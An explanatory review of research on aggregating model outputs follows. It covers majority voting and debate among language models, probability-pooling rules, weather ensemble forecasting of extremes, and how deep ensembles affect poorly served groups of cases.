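In the first version of the paper, Bahuguna attributed both gates' failures to confidence not tracking correctness, but he has withdrawn that explanation. He now thinks the entropy gate failed because it averaged over solutions of about 600 tokens, of which only one was the answer, so it mostly measured how predictable the prose was. He has no explanation for the agreement gate's failure. In the third version, he also marks as unsupported three earlier results on estimating the best number of votes from a few samples.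 When he repeated that analysis with 20 random seeds, the three results held up in only 8, 14 and 14 of the seeds.

Measuring confidence at the answer itself didn't help identify a correct minority either. Bahuguna sampled Qwen again and compared the probability of the letter it chose with that of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the leading answer, the median odds in favour of the chosen letter were at least 780 million to one. Across the benchmark, correct samples were somewhat more likely than incorrect ones to have very high confidence (82.0% against 76.2%), but he found no detectable difference among samples for the same question. Confidence can therefore help identify which questions are easy for a model, but not which of its conflicting answers to trust.

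These two models are small and old. Bahuguna also tried to test three reasoning models, but his hosting service did not offer one of them, and he could not afford outputs long enough to test the other two fairly. He cites work by Zhang and colleagues on financial questions that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer correctly about nine times in ten. Of the models' errors, 60% were highly consistent across rewordings of the question, and the two models shared these consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would by chance. Stronger models make fewer errors, but voting can't correct many of those that remain.

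### Is the correct answer there to be found?

Mathematics problems without answer options better show how often a vote discards a correct answer the model worked out, because a guess is rarely correct. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 contest problems, with 16 responses per vote. The models were DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (R1-8B), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B.

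The majority vote was correct in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 responses was correct in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, at least one response was correct 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). Bahuguna's figures for Qwen imply a corresponding rate of about 90%, and the four-option format probably explains much of the difference.

In the other 57% of wrong votes, none of the sampled responses was correct. A better selection method could not have helped, although more sampling might have produced a correct answer.

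### Rescues and regressions

Ma and Zhang call any replacement of the majority answer an override. It is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a correct one, and a regression if it does the reverse. If there are $R$ rescues and $D$ regressions in $N$ cases, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta A = \frac{R-D}{N}$$

A method with 30 rescues and 28 regressions raises accuracy as much as one with two rescues and no regressions, but it makes 28 previously correct answers wrong.

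In each test, eight further attempts at a problem could override the original vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. In the simplest version, the same model attempted the problem eight more times. Even when five matching answers were enough, this overrode only 4.5% of wrong votes and confirmed 31%. Most of the time, the new answers were too divided to do either. When the threshold was seven or eight, there were no overrides.

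Programs worked better. The same model wrote eight programs to compute the answer, and the researchers ran them. When five results had to match, there were 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. When six had to match, there were 2.59 rescues and no regressions. But a stricter threshold can only remove overrides, so a lack of regressions may only mean that the method rarely intervenes. When all eight programs had to agree, they changed the vote on only eight distinct questions.

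The same model wrote the programs, so its misunderstandings of a problem could carry over into the code. Running the code replaces only the model's calculation. In a small additional test with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang compared running the programs with asking the model to predict their outputs. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, with 15 overrides, while the predictions led to none. This suggests that execution itself helped, though the overrides involved only five distinct questions.

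Ma and Zhang also let a second model supply the eight further solutions. R1-8B's vote alone was right 69.6% of the time. With Qwen3-30B as its helper and five matching answers required, accuracy rose by 14.0 points to 83.6%. This gain is weak evidence for combining models, because Qwen3-30B alone scored 84.2% with 16 responses and 84.0% with the same eight it had supplied as a helper.

The combined method did no better because it kept R1-8B's answer whenever the stronger model's responses were too divided to override it. Raising the agreement threshold made this worse. When all eight responses had to agree, the combined method scored 13.6 points below a simple vote of those eight. Pairing gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-30B did slightly better than Qwen3-30B alone at some thresholds, but the confidence intervals for the difference all included zero.

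Liu's main results compare the panel with Qwen3-235B's own votes, not with the panel's most accurate member, so some of the gain on AIME may have come from adding stronger models. However, Liu reports that the advantage persists when the models are matched for accuracy, and attributes this to the models making different errors.

### When three models debate

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, then read and respond to each other's answers for two rounds. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions. The model in the minority was right on 175 of them (25.5%), so always siding with it would have given the wrong answer on the other 511.

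Their figures also show that unanimous answers were no more accurate than majority answers on WinoGrande, a benchmark of two-option questions about what a pronoun refers to. The majority was right on 129 of the 150 split questions (86%), and the reported accuracy implies that the models were right on about 152 of the 182 on which they all agreed (84%). The difference is small enough to be chance, but if unanimity were good evidence that an answer is correct, the unanimous answers should have been clearly more accurate. One possible reason is that some of the agreement arose when a model gave up a correct answer during the debate.

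He et al. trained a classifier to decide when to overturn the majority. It used 22 features of the debate, such as how often the models endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the dissenter introduced new arguments. The classifier corrected 39 answers and made nine correct ones wrong, a net gain of 1.7 percentage points out of a possible 10. When GPT-4o read the debates and chose the answers directly, it corrected 70 and made 94 correct ones wrong.

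The classifier's gain may be somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues chose a separate decision threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting. The best single threshold for all six benchmarks gave a gain of 1.1 points.

The classifier did best where reasoning is easiest to check. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all 11 of its changes were right. CommonsenseQA offered far more correct minority answers to recover, since the dissenter was right in 47% of splits, but only three of the classifier's five changes there were right. He et al. note that a common-sense question can have several plausible answers.

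### Checking an answer without counting votes

A correct minority answer can be recognised when there is some way to check it other than agreement. Without such a check, polling has little to offer. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) examined truthfulness in settings where answers can't be conveniently verified. Across five benchmarks, polling gave no consistent gain over a single sample, even at 25 times the cost. The public summary of *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which appears to describe the same research, covers question answering and forecasting. The reason it gives is that models often agree because they make the same mistakes.

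Aksu shows how much a check can add. Suppose it accepts a correct answer with probability $\beta$ and a wrong one with probability $\alpha$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after acceptance} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

The model in the first example gave the correct answer 40% of the time, so the odds of a correct answer were 0.40 to 0.60. An imperfect check with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.2$ multiplies those odds by four, so an answer it accepts is correct 73% of the time. A vote of 64 was correct 33% of the time, and no number of votes would match the check on this question.

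This calculation assumes that the check's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Suppose instead that the check accepts the popular wrong answer as often as the correct one, with probability 0.8, while still accepting only 20% of the scattered answers. An accepted answer is then correct only 45% of the time. He and colleagues similarly attribute GPT-4o's poor results as a judge to blind spots it shares with the models it was judging.

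Questions with known answers can also supply outside evidence by showing which features tend to accompany correct answers. The debate classifier learned from such questions, as did the ranker in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026). The ranker orders a model's sampled answers using their frequency, their length, their similarity in meaning and the consistency of the reasoning behind them. With 99 samples from Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy was higher than majority voting's, in relative terms, by 6.8% on questions about less well-known subjects, 8.0% on questions that require combining several facts, and 3.6% on mathematics. One feature measures how close an answer is to the average of all the answers, so the ranker may still pass over a correct answer that resembles none of the others.

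If every sample gives the same wrong answer, there is no correct minority answer to recover. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system for checking long tasks that looks for these shared errors. It recalculates agreed figures from the raw inputs and checks agreed interpretations against details such as the file named in the task or the period stated in the source. It also checks the finished work against the task description for requirements that every attempt missed.

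## Does an ensemble's average prediction silence a dissenting member?

A majority vote returns one answer and drops the others. When the members of an ensemble give probabilities instead of answers, a developer can pool those probabilities into one. A lone dissenting member then has some influence on the result, and the pooling rule determines how much.

Suppose ten models estimate the chance of a flood tomorrow. Nine give 0.01 and one gives 0.9. The simplest rule, linear pooling, averages the probabilities:

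$$\frac{9\times 0.01+0.9}{10}=0.099$$

The other usual rule averages logits. The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of its odds. It is −4.595 for 0.01 and 2.197 for 0.9, so the average is

$$\frac{9\times(-4.595)+2.197}{10}=-3.916$$

which converts back to a probability of about 0.02. Researchers also call this logarithmic or geometric pooling, because it takes the geometric mean of the odds. A third option is to take the maximum, 0.9.

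Linear pooling doesn't erase the dissenter, which accounts for 0.09 of the 0.099 average. But even if the dissenter were certain of a flood, the average would rise only to 0.109. Averaging logits doesn't limit one member's influence in this way, but the dissenter would have to give a probability within about $10^{-18}$ of 1 to raise the pooled probability to one half.

Averaging logits doesn't always favour the majority, however. If two models give a probability of 0.8 and a third gives 0.01, the average probability is 0.54, but averaging logits gives 0.35. The dissenter reverses the majority's prediction because its odds are 99 to 1 against, while the other two models' odds are 4 to 1 in favour. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes the same contrast between linear pooling, which tends to preserve disagreement, and logarithmic pooling, which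 favours consensus and is sensitive to probabilities near zero.

### Which rule scores best?

Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, treat these rules as members of one family, the generalized means. For each possible outcome, they compute

$$M_r=\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

from the $m$ members' probabilities, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Setting $r=1$ averages the probabilities. As $r$ approaches 0, the rule becomes logit averaging, and as $r$ grows without limit, it becomes the maximum. In the flood example the largest probabilities are 0.9 for a flood and 0.99 for no flood, so the rescaled maximum is $0.9/1.89$, or about 0.48.

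Each rule's score is the logarithm of the probability the rule gave to what happened. The table shows this score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| | Probability of a flood | Penalty if it floods | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten members' own penalties | | 4.16 | 0.24 |
| Averaging probabilities | 0.099 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| Averaging logits | 0.020 | 3.94 | 0.02 |
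| Rescaled maximum | 0.476 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that for any $r$ from 0 to 1, the pooled penalty never exceeds the average of the members' penalties, whatever the outcome. For $r\ge 0$, the generalized mean of the probabilities is at least their geometric mean, whose logarithm is the members' average score. For $r\le 1$, the generalized means add up to at most 1 across the outcomes, so rescaling never lowers them. The guarantee fails outside that range. In the table, for example, the maximum does worse than the average member when there is no flood.

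The guarantee compares the pool with the average member, so the pool can still do worse than a dissenter who is right. If the flood comes, the dissenter's penalty is only 0.11, far below that of any pooled forecast.

Which of the two usual rules is better depends on how often lone dissenters are right. In cases like this one, averaging probabilities has a lower expected penalty than averaging logits if the flood comes more than about 5% of the time, and a higher one if it comes less often.

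No single value of $r$ was best in experiments either. Razafindralambo and colleagues built ensembles of ten networks for three classification tasks. The ensembles beat the individual networks at every value of $r$ between 0 and 1. The best value was between 0.3 and 0.5 for skin lesions, between 0.6 and 1 for film reviews, and about 1.4 for a set of everyday images with 100 classes. The last value is outside the guaranteed range, so that range doesn't always contain the value that scores best.

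### When the dissenter should win

Log scores on past cases can be used to choose a pooling rule. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) instead derive the correct rule from what the probabilities mean. Their formulas cover two reports, but the ones needed here extend to ten. The same ten numbers have very different correct answers, depending on what they mean.

| What the ten probabilities are | Correct rule | Result |
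|---|---|---|
| Estimates from rival models, exactly one of which is right, each equally likely | Average the probabilities | 0.099 |
| Conclusions from independent evidence, when floods happen on 1% of days | Multiply the odds, counting the base rate once | 0.9 |
| Conclusions from independent evidence, when floods happen on 50% of days | Multiply the odds | about $10^{-17}$ |
| Chances of ten events, each contained in the next, when the question is whether any occurs | Take the maximum | 0.9 |

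In the second row, floods happen on 1% of days, so a forecast of 0.01 reflects no evidence either way. Nine such forecasts add nothing, and the correct combined forecast is the dissenter's. Both usual averages would give a much lower probability. In the third row, the same 0.01 is strong evidence against a flood, and nine independent forecasts of 0.01 are overwhelming evidence.

Tammet and colleagues show that averaging logits is exact in a narrower case, where two models have independent evidence, the base rate is one half, and both models' log-odds are twice as large as their evidence justifies. Averaging halves each logit and adds the results, which corrects the overconfidence.

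Ensemble members that learned from the same data rarely provide independent evidence, so multiplying their odds would count the same evidence several times. The first row is the usual justification for averaging their probabilities, although it assumes that one of the models is right.

Tammet and colleagues also prove that, for two reports, averaging probabilities, averaging logits and multiplying odds always give probabilities on the same side of one half. A test that only counts right and wrong decisions at that threshold can't distinguish the three methods, even when the probabilities they produce are far apart.

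### The same average from agreement and disagreement

Ten models that all give 0.099 have the same average as the nine models and the dissenter, so the average can't show whether any model dissented.

Entropy can separate the two cases if the members' own probabilities are still available. The entropy of a yes-or-no forecast measures its uncertainty:

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.69, when $p$ is one half. Now treat the pooled forecast as a mixture, as in the first row of the table: pick a member at random, then draw the outcome $Y$ from its forecast. If $Z$ is the member picked, the definition of mutual information, which measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, gives

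$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{members' own uncertainty}}+\underbrace{I(Y;Z)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability.

| | Total | Members' own uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine give 0.01, one gives 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| All ten give 0.099 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

The disagreement term is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members from the pooled forecast. The dissenter contributes 0.18 of the 0.24, so breaking the term down by member can help identify which one to examine.

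The difference matters to someone who can investigate before acting. Suppose a precaution costs \$1,000 and prevents a flood loss of \$5,000. At a probability of 0.099, the expected loss is \$495, so the precaution isn't worth buying in either case. But if exactly one model in the split ensemble is right and someone can find out which, they need to buy the precaution only if it's the dissenter. Their expected cost falls to \$145, from a 10% chance of paying \$1,000 and a 90% chance of facing an expected loss of \$50. The investigation is therefore worth up to \$350 with the split ensemble, but nothing with ten identical forecasts.

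A disagreement of zero doesn't mean that the forecast is good, since the members may share an error.

### Why squared error favours a blurred storm

Weather forecasting is a good place to test these ideas because the outcome becomes known within days. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and each run is an ensemble member. Often they summarise the runs by their mean, the best single-number forecast under squared error. To see why, suppose an outcome $Y$ has mean $\mu$ and the forecast is a constant $c$. Then

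$$E[(Y-c)^2]=E[(Y-\mu)^2]+2(\mu-c)E[Y-\mu]+(\mu-c)^2$$

The middle term is zero because $E[Y-\mu]=0$. The first term doesn't depend on $c$, and the last is zero only when $c=\mu$, so the mean gives the smallest error.

Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 10 units at either town A or town B, with equal probability. These are the squared errors, added over both towns:

| Forecast | Storm hits A | Storm hits B | Average |
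|---|---|---|---|
| Storm at A | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| No storm | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half a storm at each town | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Forecasting a storm for the wrong town earns a penalty of 200, twice the penalty for forecasting no storm. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the forecast is penalized once for missing the real storm and again for predicting one that never came. The forecast that scores best on average is a half-strength storm in each town, which will certainly not happen.

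Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show how a model learns this blurring. Let the true values have variance 1, and let the forecasts have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the truth. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho$$

which is smallest at $\sigma=\rho$. If a model can predict some feature with a correlation of only 0.6, it gets its best score by shrinking the feature to 60% of its natural size. Small features such as storm centres are the least predictable, so the model flattens them most.

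An ensemble mean smooths out extremes, and so does a single model trained on squared error, because it learns to forecast the average. Only the ensemble still has individual runs, which are sharper than the average.

Subich and colleagues changed the training loss to penalise errors in the size of features separately from errors in their position. They retrained GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, for about 26 GPU-days. This improved its effective resolution (roughly the smallest scale at which its forecasts keep realistic variation) from 1,250 km to 160 km, as well as its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds. The sharper forecast still shows only one possible future, and it may put a realistic storm over the wrong town.

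Tapiador and Verdejo, in *Single Member Selection in Ensemble Forecasting*, object to ensemble means because a mean can describe weather that no run of the model could produce. Their simplest example is a chaotic formula, $x_{n+1}=1-2x_n^2$, whose values spend most of their time near −1 and 1. The average of many runs stays near 0, and its variance is 0.006, compared with 0.5 for a single run. In a nine-member seasonal forecast, the ensemble-mean rainfall map correlated well with the real one but severely underestimated the heaviest rain.

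They also explain that people still use the mean because it has a lower squared error. At long lead times, when the forecast no longer contains useful information, a single member's squared error approaches twice the natural variance of the weather, while that of the mean of nine members approaches 1.11 times the variance. Forecasting the long-term average every day has a still lower error, exactly equal to the variance, but never predicts an extreme. A low squared error is therefore no evidence that a forecast can show one.

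Tapiador and Verdejo propose replacing the mean with the member whose values are most spread out, as measured by entropy. In their tests on five sets of 180-day forecasts, this member was consistently closer to the best member than to the worst. That is a weak result, and publishing only one member hides the other members' forecasts.

### Heat that smaller ensembles missed

Keeping the members' individual predictions reveals an extreme only if at least one member predicts it. If members are independent, a 1-in-1,000 outcome appears in about 5% of 50-member ensembles, but in nearly every ensemble of 7,424.

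Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, trained 29 machine-learned weather models and ran each from 256 sets of starting conditions, producing 7,424 forecasts for each day of summer 2023. They compared this huge ensemble with the 50-member Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), a leading physics-based system run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Ten days ahead, the IFS had no member as hot as the real temperature in 3.5% of warmer-than-average cases. The huge ensemble captured the real temperature in the vast majority of those cases. In 0.32% of cases, it missed an event that the IFS had captured.

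One of the events was a heatwave in Kansas City on 23 August 2023, when the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, reached 43°C. Ten days earlier, no IFS member predicted both the temperature and the humidity that occurred, but some of the 7,424 did. Others predicted no heatwave. As Mahesh and colleagues point out, nobody can know in advance which member will be right.

In *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) report that misses over land fell from 5.8% with the IFS to 0.6% with the huge ensemble. Part of this improvement comes simply from having more members. If the real weather were another draw from the same distribution as the $n$ members, it would fall outside their range in $2/(n+1)$ of cases, or 3.9% for 50 members and 0.03% for 7,424. Many of the IFS's misses could therefore be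 due to its small size alone. But the huge ensemble's 0.6% is about 20 times the rate expected by chance, so most of its remaining misses probably come from errors in the models, which more members wouldn't fix.

Statisticians can also try to estimate unseen extremes by fitting a curve to a small ensemble and extrapolating. Risser and colleagues did this for each place's hottest summer temperature, to estimate the level that only one member in 1,000 exceeds. On 30.6% of land, the huge ensemble was hotter than the extrapolation from the IFS, typically by 1 to 3°C.

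That comparison mixes the effect of ensemble size with differences between the two forecasting systems. At similar sizes, their distributions were statistically indistinguishable on only 22.2% of land, but on 97.1% once the researchers removed the difference in means. A cleaner test extrapolates from 58 members of the huge ensemble itself. These estimates were too cool by just under 0.25°C on average, but by as much as 4°C in some places. Their 95% uncertainty intervals were 2.7°C wide on average, which limits their use for planning.

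The hottest simulated summers never happened, so nobody can check them directly. The machine-learned models also receive no information about the state of the land surface, which the IFS includes. Paciorek and Cooley (2025) have the same difficulty checking extremes in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, which uses a different emulator, a fast machine-learned approximation of a climate model. The emulator's 10,560 simulated years include more extreme rainfall than any in its training data, but they say researchers still need to establish whether such emulators are suitable for studying these extremes.

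### Publishing the share of members

Forecasters can publish an exceedance probability, the share of members above some threshold, instead of choosing between the mean and a single member. Suppose nine members forecast 30°C, one forecasts 41°C, and the threshold for a heat warning is 40°C. The mean is 31.1°C, well below the threshold, but the exceedance probability is 10%.

This share is also an average. The forecaster counts each member as 1 if it exceeds the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, then combines these values by linear pooling. The dissenter remains visible because the forecaster applies the threshold before averaging, but the share doesn't show how far above 40°C the hot member went.

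For one forecast near Shreveport, Louisiana, Mahesh and colleagues found that 10 of 58 members exceeded an extreme-heat threshold, or 17%, with a 95% interval of 8.6% to 28%. In the huge ensemble, 1,340 of 7,424 members exceeded it, or 18%, with an interval of 17.1% to 18.9%. The two estimates were close, so the additional members mainly narrowed the interval. Neither interval accounts for errors in the models.

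A forecaster who publishes probabilities needs a score that rewards the right spread. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the ensemble's distribution with the observed value $y$:

$$\text{CRPS}=\int\left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}[y\le x]\right)^2dx=E|X-y|-\tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of members at or below $x$, and $X$ and $X'$ are members drawn independently at random. A lower score is better. At town A in the storm example, the wind rises by 0 or 10 with equal probability. An ensemble with half its members at each value scores 2.5 whatever happens. A forecast of 5 always scores 5, and a firm forecast of 10 scores 5 on average. The ensemble that shows both possibilities therefore has the best CRPS of the three, although its mean, 5, is the forecast that scores best under squared error.

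This reward is very small for rare events. If the storm hits the town with probability $p$, a forecast that leaves it out has an expected CRPS of $10p$, and an ensemble with the correct share of stormy members has $10p(1-p)$. Keeping the stormy members improves the score by only a fraction $p$, or 1% for a storm with a 1% chance.

Mahesh and colleagues saw an effect of this kind. Going from 58 to 7,424 members improved the CRPS by less than about 5%. A version of the score that considers only cases where extreme heat occurred, and only members above the threshold, improved by about 20%. But a model can do well on that version by forecasting extremes too often, because the score doesn't penalize false alarms. Mahesh and colleagues reply that the huge ensemble's ordinary CRPS and its reliability, the match between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, are no worse than the small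 ensemble's. The reliability check is the better evidence, since a few spurious extreme members would barely change the ordinary CRPS.

### Giving extreme members more weight

The power mean, which is $M_r$ without the rescaling, is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. Collard, Gentine and Zheng (2025), in *Power Ensemble Aggregation for Improved Extreme Event AI Prediction*, used it to predict whether the temperature seven days ahead would exceed a local threshold. They converted each of the 50 members' forecasts to its percentile in the local climate, expressed as a score between 0 and 1, and took the power mean of the scores.

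For temperatures in the hottest 10%, the best exponent was about 18.3. With that exponent, the flood example gives 0.79, much closer to the dissenting member's 0.9 than to the average of 0.099. The result is an alarm score, not a 79% chance of a flood.

They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen extreme case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. On the data used to choose the exponent, the power mean's AUC was 2.67% higher than that of a forecast based on the members' mean. On later data, the power mean also beat the mean at every threshold they tried, with larger gains for rarer heat. These results are compatible with the guarantee for exponents between 0 and 1, because the AUC depends only on how a method ranks the cases, while the log score depends on the probabilities themselves.

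The exponent changes how many members it takes to raise an alarm. Suppose some of the 50 members forecast heat at the 99th percentile, the rest forecast ordinary weather at the 50th, and the alarm goes off at a score of 0.9. It takes one hot member to set off the alarm with the maximum, nine with the power mean, and 28 with the mean forecast.

A rule that needs fewer members to trigger it will also raise more false alarms. If each of 50 members independently had a 2% chance of wrongly forecasting extreme heat, the maximum would raise a false alarm on 64% of ordinary days. Real members' errors are correlated, so the figure would be lower, but Collard and colleagues still reject the maximum because of its false alarms. They don't report how many the power mean raises at any particular alarm level.

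Their baseline was also the mean forecast, not the share of members above the threshold. A forecaster could get a similar effect by issuing a warning whenever that share reaches 18%, or nine members of 50. The share could still be read as a probability, and users could tell from it how often to expect a false alarm. If the forecasts are reliable, about 82% of warnings issued at exactly that level will be false alarms.

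## Do ensembles help or harm small groups of cases?

A weather ensemble can miss a single heatwave. A classifier can fail on a whole group of similar cases, again and again, with little effect on its overall score. Suppose the group makes up 2% of a test and the model classifies only 20% of it correctly. If the model gets 96.5% of the other cases right, its overall accuracy is

$$0.02\times 0.20+0.98\times 0.965\approx 0.95$$

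Raising the group's accuracy to 96.5% would add only 1.5 points to the overall score. But in a test of 1,000 cases, the group's 20 cases account for about 16 of the model's 50 errors, so someone who reads the errors could well notice a pattern.

Researchers who know which group each case belongs to can report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Here it is 20%. The figure is noisy when groups are small. If a test had 50 groups of 20 cases, and the model's true accuracy was 90% on every group, there would be an 89% chance that at least one group scored 75% or lower by luck.

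### A group that nobody had labelled

Worst-group accuracy can only be measured for groups that the data identifies. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They examined a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the cases it had missed and noticed that many showed no chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for images with a drain and 0.77 for images without one.

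About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected treated patients. The network seems to have relied partly on the drain, which doesn't help find patients who still need one. Those patients are in danger because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

Developers in medical imaging usually look for weak groups by splitting their test data on recorded attributes such as age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures tied to image features that clinical records leave out. GroupDRO, the standard training method for targeting the worst group, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Such methods have a similar limitation because they need the group structure, or an approximation of it, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes.

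Ensembles need no group labels. If averaging several models reliably helped the weakest groups, it could help even those that nobody has identified.

### Twenty networks and the weakest classes

In *FAIR-Ensemble*, Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) reported this kind of benefit. They trained 20 networks with the same design on the same images and averaged their predictions. The networks differed only in their initial weights, the order of the training images and the random changes made to each image during training. The researchers then compared the ten classes on which a single network scored lowest with the ten on which it scored highest.

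| Dataset and network | Weakest ten classes, one network → 20 | All classes | Strongest ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 49.7% → 59.1% | 73.6% → 78.2% | 92.0% → 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 44.4% → 57.3% | 71.2% → 77.0% | 91.5% → 92.9% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 16.6% → 24.8% | 49.3% → 56.5% | 84.2% → 86.6% |
| TinyImageNet, ViT | 17.2% → 22.4% | 51.2% → 57.0% | 84.2% → 85.6% |

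Overall accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, while the weakest classes were still improving at 20.

Ko and colleagues emphasise relative gains, which reached 55% for the weakest TinyImageNet classes and 5% for the strongest. The contrast is less dramatic in percentage points, and the strongest classes had little room to improve. For five of the six network designs, the weakest TinyImageNet classes' gain was within about one percentage point of the average class's. On CIFAR-100, the weakest classes gained between 1.5 and 7.2 points more than average.

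Some of that advantage probably comes from how the researchers chose the classes. A class can be among the bottom ten partly because one network happened to do badly on it, and other networks would then do better on it even without averaging. Choosing the classes with one network and measuring the gain against another would remove this effect.

A test on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, avoids the problem because its small group, blond men, doesn't depend on any network's score. The networks had to tell blond hair from dark hair, and blond men made up about 0.9% of the images. Averaging 20 networks raised accuracy on blond men from 9.44% to 21.80% and overall accuracy from 92.02% to 94.04%.

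If 9.44% is the average for the 20 networks, a majority vote could not have produced this gain. A majority vote is right on a case only if at least half the networks are, so its accuracy can be at most double their average. Averaging probabilities can do better because a few networks that give "blond" a high probability can outweigh a larger number that put it slightly below 50%. Alternatively, 9.44% may be the accuracy of one unusually weak network. Either way, the ensemble still misclassified 78% of blond men, which its overall accuracy of 94% does not show.

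### Ten networks and a wider gap

Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, found that averaging often widened the gap between groups. They trained networks to predict age, gender or race from photographs of faces, and to recognise chest X-rays with no abnormal finding. Their main results compare ensembles of ten ResNet50 networks with their average member on 15 combinations of dataset, prediction and group.

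One of their measures is the gap in true positive rates. For age, one of the two classes counts as positive, and the rate is the share of people in that class whom the model classifies correctly.

| Prediction and dataset | Groups compared | Accuracy, one network → ten | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, FairFace | Men and women | 79.4% → 81.6% | 15.3 → 17.1 points |
| Age, UTKFace | Men and women | 78.2% → 79.6% | 24.0 → 25.5 points |
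| Gender, FairFace | Under 40, and 40 or over | 89.9% → 91.3% | 11.4 → 10.7 points |

In the first row, the true positive rate rose for men and stayed the same for women. In the third row, averaging narrowed the gap, but the largest changes were increases. These increases were small compared with the gaps single networks already had.

A wider gap doesn't mean that the disadvantaged group did worse. Accuracy rose significantly for both groups on all 15 tasks, and no group's true positive rate fell significantly. In the first row, the false positive rate fell more for women than for men, which benefited women. Every one of these ensembles improved worst-group accuracy.

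The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that averaging made predictions more accurate for the worse-off groups. Ko and colleagues' CelebA averages don't show whether the gap between blond men and blond women narrowed. If accuracy on dark-haired people stayed the same, a two-point overall gain implies that accuracy on blond women, about 14% of the images, rose by about 13 points, slightly more than it did for blond men.

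### Does disagreement explain both results?

Averaging can improve on individual members only if they disagree, and both papers use this to explain their results. Ko and colleagues measured churn, the share of images on which two networks predict different classes. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, churn was 39.89% in the weakest classes and 7.78% in the strongest. The networks failed on different images in the weak classes, so averaging could correct more errors there.

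Schweighofer and colleagues used a measure based on the probabilities. For a case with true label $y$, to which the $m$ members assign probabilities $p_i(y)$, it is

$$\ln\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i(y)\right)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i(y)$$

averaged over the cases in a group. If two members give the true label 0.9 and 0.3, the value is 0.14. If both give 0.6, it is 0. Unlike the entropy measure of disagreement, this one requires the true label. Groups differed substantially on it in the tasks where averaging changed the gap, and only slightly where it didn't.

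This is weaker evidence of a cause than it looks, because the formula is the ensemble's log score minus its average member's log score. By definition, a group with a higher value gains more in log score from averaging. The empirical finding is that these gains also appear in the decisions.

Schweighofer and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They built pairs of clothing images, each showing either two T-shirts or two shirts. Each pair repeated the same image in the first group and contained two different images in the second. Networks could learn to rely on either image in the second group, so they disagreed more on those pairs. Averaging helped the second group but made no significant difference to the first, and the gap in true positive rates between the groups grew from 8.0 to 13.3 percentage points.

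A further version of the experiment paired each image with random noise for one group, and with a blend of noise and a second image for the other. As the second image became clearer, disagreement rose and averaging widened the gap more. But the second image also adds information about the label, and single networks became more accurate too, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of better evidence.

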